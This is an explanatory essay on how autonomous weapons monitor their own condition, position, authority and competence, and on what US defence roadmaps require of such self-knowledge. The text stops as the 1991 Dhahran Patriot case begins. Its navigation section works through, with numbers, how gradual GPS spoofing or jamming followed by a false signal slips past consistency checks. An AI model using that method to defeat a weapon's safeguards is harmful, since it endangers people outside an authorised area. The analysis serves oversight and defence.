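# Self-awareness in autonomous weapons: what the weapon must know about itself, and what this means for oversight

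## What does it mean for a weapon to be aware of itself?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once launched or switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Its sensors and software search for something that fits a stored description of a target, and the weapon attacks when they find a match. Guns that defend ships against incoming missiles work this way, as do some small aircraft that circle over an area until a target appears. Governments have discussed rules for such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting an international instrument and left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

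An autonomous weapon carries out decisions that people made earlier, sometimes hours earlier. Some of the assumptions behind those decisions are about the weapon itself, such as that its camera works, its clock is right, and it is still inside the area where it may attack. Defence planners call a system's ability to keep track of such things self-awareness, and the ability they want is closer to a car's dashboard than to a mind.

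### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition above follows *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive from the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). The full definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without an operator's input, even if the operator can override it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive changed "human operator" in the 2012 version to "operator". Because the directive defines an operator as a person, the change matters little.

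In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen examines the directive's definition phrase by phrase. "Once activated" implies that somebody activates the weapon, so it does not switch itself on. "Select" is harder to interpret, because a programmer who writes a target description into software has already selected something, perhaps years before the launch. Schraagen takes the directive to concern what happens after activation, when the weapon picks out objects of a certain class, such as radars, ships or tanks, over a wide area, and no person has chosen the particular object.

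Even Phalanx and Goalkeeper, two ship-defence guns from the 1970s that use no artificial intelligence, meet this definition. Operators set limits for the speed and angle of an approaching object, and the gun tracks and fires at anything within them, including friendly aircraft. Some scholars use a much stricter definition, which requires a machine that can alter its own internal rules or define its own goals. Schraagen objects on practical grounds that such definitions would exclude every weapon now in service, and that calling those weapons "highly automated" instead would not make them any less lethal.

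"Automated" and "autonomous" are also defined in conflicting ways. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, uses "automated" for systems that follow prescriptive rules and cannot deviate from them. It calls a system autonomous if it can compose and choose among courses of action, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. The Phalanx is automated under the Board's definition but is an autonomous weapon system under the directive's. Both usages persist because "autonomous" can describe different aspects of a system. Williams and Scharre distinguish three in *Autonomous Systems*, a volume they edited for NATO: the task a machine performs, how sophisticated the machine is, and how much control people keep while it performs the task. A landmine, for example, is unsophisticated, yet nobody controls when it explodes. In "autonomous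 weapon system", the adjective refers to the task of selecting and engaging targets and doesn't imply that the system is sophisticated.

Williams would replace the term with "system with autonomous functions". Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, likewise ask which functions of a given weapon run without a person. Williams thinks the difference between automatic and autonomous hardly matters for human control. The difference matters more for predicting what a system will do, because an automatic system always gives the same output for the same inputs, while an autonomous one may not. The Board warns that if the system also learns, its behaviour will change until the tests it passed before entering service no longer cover it.

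### From search to strike

A loitering munition is an aircraft with a built-in warhead. It flies a search pattern and dives into a target when it finds one. The Israeli Harpy does this against enemy radars. Suppose an army launches a loitering munition that uses a camera to find tanks. It leaves at noon on a two-hour mission over a search area ten kilometres square, and in the second hour the camera begins to fail.

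People make most of the decisions before launch. Programmers define which image features count as a tank. A commander and staff decide that an attack is worthwhile, choose the area and hours, and judge how likely civilians are to be there. After launch, the machine steers the search pattern, and its software picks out an object in the camera picture, tracks it from frame to frame and compares it with the stored description. If several objects match, the software ranks them. The munition then selects one, times its dive, homes in and detonates. The person who launched it may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) puts this point at the centre of the dispute over these weapons.

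Much of this automation is old. Williams and Scharre describe a pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. Sensors help identify the enemy aircraft and the missile guides itself to the target, but the pilot decides to attack that aircraft. In the tank munition, software makes that decision.

People can still control whether the munition commits to an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so the munition sends its picture, keeps circling, and attacks only if the operator approves. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene, so the munition dives unless the operator calls it off in time. The human is usually said to be "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene, for instance because jamming has cut the radio link. The arrangement can change during a single flight. People have to decide in advance what the munition will do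 if it loses its link, and the options that Williams and Scharre list range from flying home to hunting mobile targets.

The Defense Science Board sees a further use for a person on the loop, who may permit an action outside the system's design constraints to exploit an opportunity that planners did not foresee. In the Board's scheme, a person in the loop confirms actions and blocks those outside the constraints. In both cases, somebody has to know that the action falls outside the constraints, and when the aircraft is out of sight, that information has to come from the aircraft.

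Schraagen doubts that it matters so much who commits to the target. A person chooses the specific object that a guided missile attacks, but only describes the class of object that a loitering munition attacks. Since people set the parameters in both cases, he treats the difference as one of degree and calls all present weapons "boundedly autonomous". He is right that people set the parameters, but the tank munition may strike an object no person has seen, ninety minutes after the last human decision. Both the area and the munition can change in that time. If the machine doesn't make the checks a person would have made at the moment of attack, nobody does.

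### Self and surroundings

System self-awareness is a system's knowledge of its own condition, state, limits and competence, where "knowledge" means data that the control software can use. Environmental awareness is the system's knowledge of its surroundings, including weather, jamming, other forces and civilians.

The Defense Science Board also distinguishes self-awareness from environmental awareness. Its examples of self-awareness range from knowing the battery level to recognising that the system has left the conditions its designers assumed. It classes ice on a wing, jammed communications and false GPS signals under environmental awareness. A few pages later, however, the Board extends self-awareness to include external factors. This is understandable because a false GPS signal comes from outside the aircraft but corrupts its record of its own position. A system must also measure the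 conditions around it to detect that it has left its design envelope, the range of conditions for which engineers designed and tested it.

So the two kinds of awareness share sensors and can fail together, but they are still worth distinguishing. The presence of a bus full of civilians beside the tank is a fact about the surroundings, while the camera's ability to show such a bus is a fact about the munition.

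Self-awareness in the engineering sense does not require consciousness. Nobody thinks a phone is conscious, but a phone that displays its battery level has a little self-awareness in this sense.

The word still misleads, as researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, had already said of "autonomous". Murphy and Shields (2012), in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, listed among common misperceptions the belief that autonomy provides independent thought and action, when programming bounds what the machine can do. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, call "autonomous system" a misnomer, because no machine or person is competent in every situation, while even a thermostat looks autonomous if its task is narrow enough. Conn and colleagues worry that talk of weapons acting without people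 brings to mind "thinking machines" that decided to attack, and Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, found claims from some technologists and acquisition programmes that computers will match or surpass human reasoning. "Self-awareness" is also misleading because a self-aware person can sense that something is wrong without knowing what, whereas a weapon detects only what its engineers equipped it to measure. A commander who takes the word at face value may therefore read the absence of a warning as proof that all is well. The word also makes it easier to treat the weapon as a party to the decision, but, as Bradshaw and colleagues insist, only people bear responsibility for consequences and delegate authority to machines.

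### Five kinds of self-knowledge

A weapon may have five kinds of information about itself: condition, state, authority, competence and history. Each covers a different part of the tank munition's situation at 13:20, when it has been in the air for eighty minutes and its camera is failing.

Condition means the health of the hardware and software, such as battery charge, working sensors and faults. For example, a munition might have 35 per cent of its charge left and a normal motor temperature, while a self-test has found that part of its image sensor no longer responds. The weapon can measure much of this directly, but a self-test can miss faults it wasn't designed to detect. This one checks the camera's electronics, so it would miss mud on the lens.

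State is where the munition is, what time it is and what weapons it has left. The navigation system places it two kilometres inside the eastern edge of the search area, and it has forty minutes left and one unused warhead. The camera fault doesn't affect these values unless the munition also navigates by using the camera to compare the ground below with a stored map. In that case, a single fault damages its knowledge of both its condition and its state.

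The munition's authority to attack is granted by people and can't be measured by a sensor. The munition carries a copy of its terms: the boundaries of the area, an expiry time of 14:00, and tanks as the only permitted target. The Defense Science Board would let only humans change mission parameters or rules of engagement. That protects the terms people set, but it doesn't keep the munition's copy current. If the commander withdraws permission at 13:10 and jamming blocks the message, the copy is intact but out of date. The software checks authority by comparing the munition's position and clock with the stored limits, so the check also depends on the munition's knowledge of its own state. A navigation error of a few hundred metres near the boundary can make the software treat a forbidden attack as permitted.

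The munition still has the authority to attack tanks, but the failing camera has made it worse at recognising them. This reduces its competence, which is how reliably it can do its task here and now. Suppose that in trials, with a clear picture in daylight, 95 of every 100 objects that the software labelled as tanks really were tanks. Nobody has measured the rate with a third of the picture missing, and no gauge on board displays it. Even with a faultless camera, fresh snow or camouflage netting could spoil recognition. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to do a job unaided, from self-directedness, the freedom to do it without outside control. At 13:20 the munition's self-sufficiency has dropped and its self-directedness has not, a combination they call over-trust. An operator who recalled the munition for a trivial camera fault would make the opposite error,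 under-reliance.

History is the record of what the munition has done and why. The log might include a first camera fault at 13:12, two restarts, and at 13:16 an object that the software labelled as a tank, then dropped as a target when the object left the search area. In flight, this record helps in interpreting the other readings, because a third restart in ten minutes is more worrying than a first. Investigators can use it afterwards. The Defense Science Board asks for a record of the machine's reasoning that nobody can alter and that people can understand. A munition that destroys itself in the attack can leave such a record only if it transmits the log beforehand. For systems that learn, the Board also suggests giving human teammates a training history, similar to the rank and service record by which soldiers can judge a colleague. An operator who knows that this munition learned to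 recognise tanks from desert footage has reason to doubt its identifications over snow, even if its camera is working well.

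## What do defence roadmaps say a weapon should know about itself?

Every few years the US Department of Defense publishes a roadmap for unmanned systems, which are aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels without a crew on board. They include armed drones and robots that carry supplies. In each roadmap, the Department sets out the technologies it would like the armed services and their suppliers to pursue over about the next 25 years. The roadmaps are not binding. The *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) begins with imagined missions that it says "do not serve as requirements". Each service works out its own needs and takes them through a separate approval process.

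Self-knowledge came into the roadmaps gradually. In 2011 the planners relied on safeguards outside the machine. By 2014 they wanted the machine to monitor its own health, mostly to save on maintenance. In 2016 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department, linked self-awareness to trust. In the next roadmap, the planners kept the Board's definition of autonomy, but in the section on trust they called for explanations instead of self-awareness.

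### Safeguards outside the machine

In 2011 the Department of Defense wanted more autonomy mainly to save labour. The Air Force needed 1,750 pilots to keep 65 drone patrols in the air around the clock, and a senior general complained about analysts who stared at "Death TV" for hours in case something moved. The Department called a system autonomous if it chooses its own behaviour to reach a goal set by people, even in situations nobody predicted. It credited part of this description to a 2004 study by the NATO Industrial Advisory Group, through which defence companies advise the alliance. The description does not cover what the system knows about itself.

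The Department also sorted systems into four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person makes every decision. At the second, a person switches individual functions on and off, as a driver does with cruise control. At the third, the machine can start actions of its own within tasks that a person has assigned, and at the highest, it turns a person's goals into tasks without further help. The levels measure how much people take part, not the machine's condition, so the tank-hunting munition with the failing camera would stay at the level it had at take-off. The Department wanted the level to change during a mission, but according to the operator's workload and apparent intentions, so the machine would have to monitor its operator rather than itself.

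When a machine combines a camera with radar and other instruments, the Department wanted its software to cope if one of them fails or misleads. It treated this as part of understanding the environment, although the condition of a sensor is a fact about the machine itself. For example, a camera facing the sun produces a washed-out picture, and drifting cloud changes the light so often that the software has to recalibrate the image continually. Software that recognised the problem could regroup the remaining sensors and carry on. However, the number of possible groupings grows exponentially with the number of sensors, and in 2011 the Department thought that the computing needed to choose well among them was at an early stage.

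In discussing trust, the Department wrote that machines "lack the human ability to step outside a problem" and reconsider a new situation in light of what the commander wanted. A soldier sent to find tanks in a valley might see that the crews have surrendered and wonder whether the order still makes sense, while an algorithm that excels at finding tanks will keep finding them. The Department expected such algorithms to fail badly in situations they had not been programmed for.

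Its remedies all lie outside the machine. Independent "red teams" would look for bad behaviour under realistic conditions, control measures would limit the damage when something fails, and policies would keep a system operating appropriately after a malfunction or an unexpected event. This reasoning is sound, because if a machine can't notice when it has moved outside the problem it was built for, people must set its limits in advance.

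The Department offered no experimental evidence for its claim, which describes software that engineers had written for specific problems by 2011. The claim also concerns a harder task than most warnings require. Software can compare a battery voltage or a wind speed with a stored limit without reconsidering the mission. But stored limits help only with dangers that somebody foresaw. The Department gives volcanic ash as an example of something autonomy may handle badly, and nobody can reliably predict how ash will spread when an eruption begins.

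### Health, position and cost

The next edition, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014), notes that research and procurement funds for unmanned aircraft had fallen by a third in a single year. Much of the self-knowledge it called for in machines would save money on repairs. Many systems had to support missions of 24 to 30 hours, so they needed parts that rarely fail. The Department thought built-in tests might be adequate for a single replaceable unit, but poor integration still caused problems for the whole system.

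The planners set goals on a timeline from 2013 to beyond 2030. Existing systems would get algorithms that monitor hardware and predict failures. Designers would then develop monitoring and prediction together and combine data from several sensors. In the long run, troubleshooting would work at the level of individual components, and the services would store all the health data. Engines would also need to keep running in a degraded state after a fault or return themselves to normal.

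Such knowledge is mainly useful to mechanics. If a squadron knows that an engine will need a new part in forty hours, it can schedule the repair. The same forecast is less useful for a loitering munition, which may sit in storage for years and flies only once. There, it would mainly help someone decide which round to launch.

The Department of Defense called navigation a key enabler of autonomy, since an aircraft with the wrong position or time will steer badly and point its sensors at the wrong place. Its computer needs constant readings of position, speed and drift to choose a route and keep out of restricted areas. The planners wanted precise position and timing even without GPS, but didn't specify how precise.

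One firm demand in the 2014 edition is that unmanned platforms carry an emergency transmitter that sends out their GPS position, so that their owners can recover them quickly or target them with a weapon to destroy the secret data on board. This is a form of self-report, but it doesn't help anyone supervising an attack.

Army researchers, whose plans the Department included, already wanted robots to explain their own behaviour and seek guidance when they needed it. They listed this under "talk", one of five kinds of robot work alongside thinking, looking, moving and working. They wrote that existing robots "cannot explain what they are doing - primarily because they don't know". On this view, a machine needs an internal record of its aims and choices before it can give a true account of them.

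However, the experiment that the Army's research alliance planned for 2014 had little to do with a robot's limits. In the scenario, four or five soldiers approach a building that a fugitive has entered, and their commander orders a robot to cover the back door. The robot has to understand the order, move safely to a good vantage point, watch the back of the building and report anything important that happens there. The plan doesn't include a report from the robot that glare has blinded its camera, leaving the door uncovered.

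For payloads and weapons, the Department asked for operators and intelligence staff to receive notices of changes and of the system's status, so that they can monitor the system and override it if necessary. The Department did not specify what a status notice should contain or how soon it should arrive.

### Self-awareness as a condition of trust

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) discusses self-awareness by name. In November 2014, the Department of Defense had asked the Board what was preventing wider use of autonomy in all its missions, so the study covers planning software as well as machines that move. Weapons are a small part of the subject, as the Board considered the overwhelming majority of potential military uses of autonomy non-lethal.

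The 2011 definition of autonomy has nothing equivalent to the word "itself" in the Board's definition. The Board refers readers to a talk by L.G. Shattuck for its terms, given at a 2015 workshop on the changing role of people in air transport, so the wording may come more from civil aviation than from weapons. The Board's previous report on autonomy, which Murphy and Shields led in 2012, had set aside the command and control of autonomous systems as an unsolved problem.

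The Board's central concern was trust. Armed forces usually can't arrange a place to suit their robots, as a company often can with a warehouse, and they face people who are trying to deceive or destroy the machine. Good design and testing can't remove all the variation this causes, so people also need a way to tell during a mission whether the machine is still within what the Board called its "envelope of competence".

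The Defense Science Board's study lists six barriers to such trust. One is a lack of self-awareness or environmental awareness, and others include machine reasoning that differs from human reasoning, clumsy interfaces and software that keeps learning. The board's range of self-awareness runs from knowing the battery level to recognising that design assumptions have failed. A voltmeter can measure the battery level, but to recognise that its designers' assumptions have failed, a machine needs those assumptions in some stored form and a way to check them.

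The Board suggested two ways to do this. Engineers can store the operating limits, such as a maximum wind speed or a minimum light level, and have the software compare its readings with them. More ambitiously, the machine can simulate its own behaviour during the mission, both inside and outside the envelope. If the munition banks left and its real turn is much wider than the simulated one, something has changed, even if no single reading has crossed a limit.

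The Board said that the proper limits depend on the situation, may shift over time and may contradict what the designers assumed. This is a problem for both methods. If a simulation contains the designers' mistake, its results will match the machine's in the cases where a warning is needed.

The Board also wanted the machine to share what it knows with people and other machines. It wrote that a system needs to supply information about its health and surroundings "in response to commands or requests", but only that it "can" tell its teammates when it has left its envelope or expects to. An operator knows to ask about the battery but has no reason to ask about a camera that seems to be working, so the system has to report a fault there unprompted. Unprompted reports matter even more under jamming, because a munition that reports only when asked will report nothing if the request is blocked.

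In its recommendations, the Board wrote of "self-monitoring" instead of self-awareness. It wanted the Department's head of acquisition to make developers plan and budget for self-monitoring from the earliest stages. For cyber security, it recommended more specifically that systems monitor themselves for false signals, unauthorised access and intrusion, and alert the operator. Neither recommendation mentions the subtle ability to recognise that design assumptions have failed.

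The Board did expect some progress on that ability. Its technology forecast listed trust calibration "under defined conditions" as likely to be available in the near term. The forecast did not cover undefined conditions, where a machine most needs to recognise its limits.

### Explanations instead

The Department of Defense's roadmap for 2017–2042 uses the Board's definition of autonomy almost word for word, including the word "itself". Read literally, the definition makes self-knowledge part of autonomy. The roadmap's section on trust also begins like the Board's, by describing trust as complex and multidimensional and citing the same 2013 article.

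The resemblance ends there. The Department wanted an autonomous system to be transparent while it runs, explain its decisions and actions, and communicate its goals and plans in a concise, usable form. People would build trust by continually assessing the system's behaviour, starting in development. The Department worried about three obstacles: distrust among soldiers and the public, talks at the United Nations about prohibiting lethal systems, and artificial intelligence's inability to reason about ethics across the range of situations that armed forces meet. The section doesn't mention batteries, faults or design limits.

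An explanation of why a weapon identified a target may not warn the operator that the identification is unreliable. Suppose a munition labels an object as a tank and reports that it detected a turret, a long barrel and tracks. This explanation may accurately describe how the software reached its answer, and may convince the operator, without revealing that a third of the picture is missing or that the missing part might have shown a red cross on the vehicle. Sending only "camera degraded, identification unreliable" would serve the operator better, even though it doesn't explain the munition's choice. Explanations can include such limits, but the Department didn't ask for this.

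The older idea partly survives in the chapter on collaboration between people and machines. The Department of Defense wanted displays that give both sides a shared awareness of each other's "state/intent". It also wanted researchers to test new displays while varying how reliable the machine is and where its competence ends. Such a test could show whether operators notice when the machine is beyond its competence, but it doesn't require the machine to detect this, because the experimenters set the limit.

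*Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), a study from the office of the Air Force's Chief Scientist, treats trust more broadly. Its chapter on "tenets of trust" has separate sections on situation awareness, transparency, design and training. The study applies the stages of situation awareness to machines as well as people. It also describes a regress between teammates, where each has a model of the other that includes the other's model of them, and so on. An operator with the tank munition is in this position, because she has to judge both what the munition can see and whether its model of what it can see is accurate. A disclaimer states that the study's opinions aren't necessarily those of the Air Force.

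### Where weapons come in

When these planners discuss weapons, they write about human control, targets and warheads. In 2011 the Department of Defense stated that its armed unmanned systems used lethal force only at the lowest level of autonomy, where a person decides whether to attack and which target. The exceptions were defensive systems on crewed ships and at bases, which had worked under human supervision for decades. The Department wrote that people would keep making both decisions for the foreseeable future. That may be why self-knowledge seemed less urgent for weapons than for navigation or repairs. But a person who decides from a distance can see only what the machine's camera shows of the target.

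In the 2014 roadmap's separate section on weapons, the Department of Defense set four aims for weapons designed to suit unmanned systems. None concerns what the weapon knows about itself. The aims are warheads of adjustable power, guidance that works in bad weather and clutter, suitability for the conditions in which unmanned systems fly, and standard parts that fit several systems.

The same section describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small munition similar to the tank munition. It was designed to search a wide area in swarms and destroy mobile targets without help. Its developers later added a link that let a human controller choose another target or abort the attack "when required". The Department didn't describe what the munition would send the controller to show that an abort was required. Video might let the controller see a bus beside the target, but not necessarily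 detect that the navigation system was drifting.

In its roadmap for 2017–2042, the Department of Defense envisioned armed machines that fight beside soldiers as "wingmen". Such a machine could identify and track targets, rank threats, assess damage after an attack and keep track of friendly forces to avoid hitting them. The operator could then concentrate on the threat and the decision to engage. These tasks all concern the machine's surroundings rather than its own condition. If the operator leaves identification to the wingman, somebody or something must check that its sensors are fit for the job, but the Department didn't assign that task.

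### How much the documents require

The table sets out what each document would have a system know about itself.

| Document | Subject | What the system should know about itself | For whose use | Measurable requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, roadmap for 2011–2036 | Unmanned systems in general | Which sensors have failed or mislead | The system's own software | None in the chapter on autonomy |
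| Department of Defense, roadmap for 2013–2038 | Unmanned systems in general, with a section on weapons | Health and coming failures; position, speed and time; status of payload and weapons | Maintenance crews, navigation software, and operators who may override | A timeline for health monitoring, without performance figures |
| Defense Science Board, 2016 | Autonomy in all missions, mostly non-lethal | Health; whether it is within its design limits; signs of intrusion | The system itself, other machines, operators and commanders | None in the recommendations on self-monitoring |
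| Department of Defense, roadmap for 2017–2042 | Unmanned systems in general, with a section on weapons | Its decisions, goals and plans; its state and intent | Operators | None in the sections on trust and weapons |

A measurable requirement for the tank munition might be that it must detect the loss of a quarter of its picture within five seconds in 99 of 100 trials, with no more than one false alarm in fifty flights. A test team could check whether a supplier's munition met that requirement. Planners usually leave such figures to the specification of a particular weapon, so their absence from a roadmap doesn't prove that weapon programmes lack them. But it does mean that a supplier could call a munition "self-aware" just because it has a battery gauge, and these documents give no grounds for rejecting the claim.

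Defence planners made their most detailed demands where engineers already had something to measure. They set a sequence of goals for hardware health spanning more than fifteen years, and they listed the readings that the navigation computer needs. They were much vaguer about competence. The Defense Science Board came closest to a specific demand with its envelope of competence, but it gave no rule for drawing the envelope and no figure for how often a machine may be wrong about whether it is inside.

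## How does a weapon know its own condition, position and time?

A weapon has to infer its own condition from measurements. Its sensors turn heat, voltage or acceleration into numbers, and its software compares those numbers with a reference, such as a stored limit, a second sensor's reading or a prediction. A result like "motor normal" means only that a comparison came out within limits. If the limit or the prediction is wrong, the result can be wrong even when every part works as designed.

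### Built-in tests

A built-in test is a check that equipment runs on itself without outside instruments. Military electronics typically run such tests when switched on, repeat some in the background, and run longer ones when a mechanic requests them. The simplest test compares a reading with stored limits, such as checking that a battery's voltage is between 22 and 29 volts. Other tests feed in a known signal and check what comes out. For example, a thermal camera can close a shutter of even temperature in front of its sensor. Every point in the picture should then be equally bright, and any point that differs is faulty. The shutter sits behind the lens, so this test misses mud on the outside of the lens.

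Software needs checks too. A watchdog timer is a small separate circuit that counts down, and the main program has to reset it every fraction of a second. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and restarts the processor. Such a timer could have caused the two restarts in the tank munition's log.

Detecting a fault is easier than finding its cause. If the camera, radio and motor controller all stop responding at once, the likely cause is their shared power supply. Engineers therefore work out in advance which tests each fault would cause to fail, and the software looks for the fault that best matches the tests that failed. Some parts, such as detonators, cannot be tested this way because they work only once. Testers instead fire a sample from each batch and infer how reliable the rest are.

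Tests also raise false alarms, and when faults are rare, most alarms can be false even if the test is accurate. Suppose one flight in 200 has a fault, and a test detects 95 per cent of faults but also raises an alarm on 2 per cent of healthy flights. Over 20,000 flights, the test detects 95 of the 100 faults and raises 398 false alarms. About 81 per cent of its alarms are false, although it classifies 98 per cent of flights correctly.

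Testers have found this problem in service aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared ‘Effective,’ But Full Extent of Capabilities in Combat* reports that the Pentagon's test office found a significant number of false alarms from the built-in tests of the F-15 fighter's new electronic warfare system, though the number later improved. The same magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said* says a congressman who had talked to maintainers at one base reported an 80 per cent false-positive rate in the F-35 fighter's diagnostic software. That figure is old and second-hand. If it is the share of alarms that were false, the test could still be as accurate as the one in the example, but mechanics who find nothing wrong four times out of five may stop investigating alarms.

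### Forecasting failure

Prognostics means forecasting when a part will fail or run out. The usual method is to follow a measurement over time and work out when it will cross a limit. If the vibration of an engine bearing has reached 2.0 millimetres per second, is rising by 0.05 per flight hour, and must not exceed 4.0, the bearing has about 40 hours left. If the true rise could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.08 per hour, a useful forecast gives the full range of 25 to 50 hours.

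A loitering munition needs a forecast about its battery, though it has little use for one about its bearings. At 13:20 the tank munition has been flying for 80 minutes and has 35 per cent of its charge left. If it took off fully charged, it has used about 0.81 per cent a minute, and at that rate the remaining charge will last 43 minutes. Its mission ends at 14:00, so it needs 40. If a headwind raises consumption by a tenth, the charge will last only 39 minutes. The battery gauge would show 35 per cent in both cases, so the software has to combine the gauge reading with an estimate of the wind.

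In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) identified 42 military systems that could manage some aspect of their own functioning or survival. These systems could recharge or refuel themselves, or detect and diagnose faults. Self-repair was still experimental. Some researchers were working on robots built from identical modules that can eject a broken module and replace it with a spare.

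Most of the faults that systems could detect were basic. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the example of the SW-4, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. It could recognise engine failure, a lost data link, and vortex ring state, in which a helicopter sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. A person remotely controlled or supervised every system with health functions, and the functions served mainly to reduce the work of operators and mechanics. The count of 42 may be very inaccurate because, as Boulanin and Verbruggen warn, sales brochures and news articles rarely mention such functions.

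Later evidence comes mainly from aircraft maintenance and shows slow progress. The Department of Defense issued an interim policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the armed services had begun pilot programmes but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. Army and Navy officials said forecasts may have prevented accidents on Apache helicopters and F/A-18 fighters, but acknowledged that their experience was limited. The services generally had no measures for judging the results.

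GAO made 16 recommendations, and seven were still open in January 2026. Six of the seven concern measuring or monitoring results. The Navy had completed all four of its recommendations, but the Army expected that it might not have suitable measures until 2027. So the services use forecasting in places, but have published little showing how often the forecasts are right.

The F-35 has one of the most ambitious systems for monitoring its own condition, and much of it is on the ground. DOT&E (2024), a report from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, describes squadron-level servers that process data from the aircraft to identify faults and track the remaining life of critical parts, especially in the engine. The servers need to exchange data with national and central systems for all their functions to work. In August 2023, testers flew F-35As with the squadron's equipment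 offline, but DOT&E considered the trial limited and wanted more testing. A weapon that depends on such an arrangement carries only part of the information about its own condition, and can't get the rest when it loses its link to the ground.

### Comparing a predicted position with a measured one

Inertial navigation lets an aircraft work out its position without outside help. Accelerometers measure each change in speed, gyroscopes measure each turn, and a computer adds up the changes from a known starting point. Nobody can jam this, but small errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads too high by a thousandth of a metre per second squared, roughly a ten-thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the position error after ten minutes is ½ × 0.001 × 600², or 180 metres. After twenty minutes it is roughly four times as large.

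A satellite receiver's errors don't build up as inertial errors do, but the signals it receives are faint. A jammer can drown them out, and a "spoofer" can imitate them and give the receiver a false position. Navigation software therefore combines the two sources. It predicts the position from inertial data, compares the prediction with each satellite fix and, if the two are close enough, uses the fix to correct the prediction.

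To decide what is "well enough", the software needs to know how large a gap to expect. Suppose that, in the east–west direction, the prediction has a standard deviation of 8 metres and the satellite fix one of 6 metres. If their errors are independent, the variances add up to 64 + 36 = 100, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of 10 metres. The software then calculates the squared normalised error:

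(measured position − predicted position)² ÷ variance of the gap

Now a fix arrives 45 metres east of the prediction. The score is 45² ÷ 100, or 20.25. If the errors follow a bell curve, 99.9 per cent of genuine fixes score below 10.83, so the software rejects this one and continues with its prediction. With these figures, it would reject any fix more than about 33 metres from the prediction.

A single rejection is a weak warning, because a two-hour flight at one fix per second produces 7,200 fixes, and about seven genuine ones will fail the test by chance. But a long run of rejections means that either the receiver or the prediction has gone wrong.

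Jamming weakens the test. Without fixes, the prediction becomes less certain, so the software has to accept fixes further from it. If the prediction's standard deviation has grown to 180 metres after ten minutes, the software will accept a fix nearly 600 metres away, because a genuine one might well be that far from the prediction. An attacker can exploit this by jamming the receiver for a while and then sending it a false signal that would have failed the test at the start.

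### A false signal that passes

An attacker can shift the aircraft's recorded position gradually, without jamming. The false signal can start at the aircraft's true position and move 5 metres further away with each update. If the software adopts each accepted fix as its new starting point, the next gap is again 5 metres, so every fix scores 5² ÷ 100, or 0.25, and passes the test easily. After sixty updates, the recorded position is 300 metres from the real one.

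Real navigation software usually moves its position estimate only part of the way towards each fix. In the example, the prediction is a little less certain than the fix, so the best correction covers 64 per cent of the gap between them. The estimate then lags behind the false signal, but the gap settles at about 7.8 metres and the score at 0.61, which still passes.

At 13:20 the tank munition's navigation system places it two kilometres inside the eastern edge of its search area. If a false signal makes its calculated position drift west at 5 metres per second, the software will steer east to compensate. In under seven minutes the munition could be outside the area while its records still show it on its intended path. Its copy of the boundary would be intact, and the check on its authority to attack would still pass.

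Averaging the gaps over many updates makes a drift easier to detect, because random gaps fall on both sides of the prediction and tend to cancel out, whereas a drift pushes them all the same way. If genuine errors are independent from one update to the next, the normalised score for the average of *n* gaps of 5 metres is 0.25 × *n*. It passes the threshold of 10.83 at the 44th update, when the false signal is 220 metres off. A slower attack gets further before the test detects it. At 1 metre per update, the score grows by 0.01 per update, so detection takes 1,083 updates and just over a kilometre of drift.

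A better defence is a sensor that the same false signal can't affect. A camera can match the ground below with a stored map, a radar altimeter can compare terrain height with the map, and a star tracker can use the stars. Suppose the camera gives a position with a standard deviation of 20 metres, and the navigation system estimates its own standard deviation at 10 metres. The variance of the gap between the two positions is 400 + 100 = 500. After fifteen updates, when the false signal has moved the recorded position by 75 metres, the score is 75² ÷ 500, or 11.25, which is high enough to expose the drift. At 300 metres the score would be 180.

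The sensor has to be independent in practice. If the software has been correcting the inertial navigation with false satellite fixes for several minutes, the inertial position will match them and can't reveal the error. Designers can keep a separate inertial estimate that receives no corrections, though it will drift by the 180 metres or so calculated above.

When two sources disagree, the software can't tell which is wrong without a third source or some other reason to doubt one of them, such as a sudden rise in the strength of the satellite signal. Map-matching fails over water, in cloud and over fresh snow, and the tank munition's failing camera has already lost a third of its picture. In its 2014 roadmap, the Department of Defense wanted precise position and timing without GPS. For this munition, that would depend on the failing camera.

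Satellite signals also provide the time, and a weapon that loses them falls back on its own clock. A good quartz clock may be wrong by one part in a million, or about 7 milliseconds over a two-hour flight. That makes no difference to a permission that expires at 14:00, but it matters much more when a computer has to predict the position of something moving at five times the speed of sound. In 1991, a timing error of almost exactly one part in a million in such a prediction contributed to the deaths of 28 people.

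### The clock at Dhahran

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that uses radar to track aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at them. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. Another 97 people were wounded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, and no Patriots were fired. The battery protecting Dhahran's air base had been running for over 100 hours.

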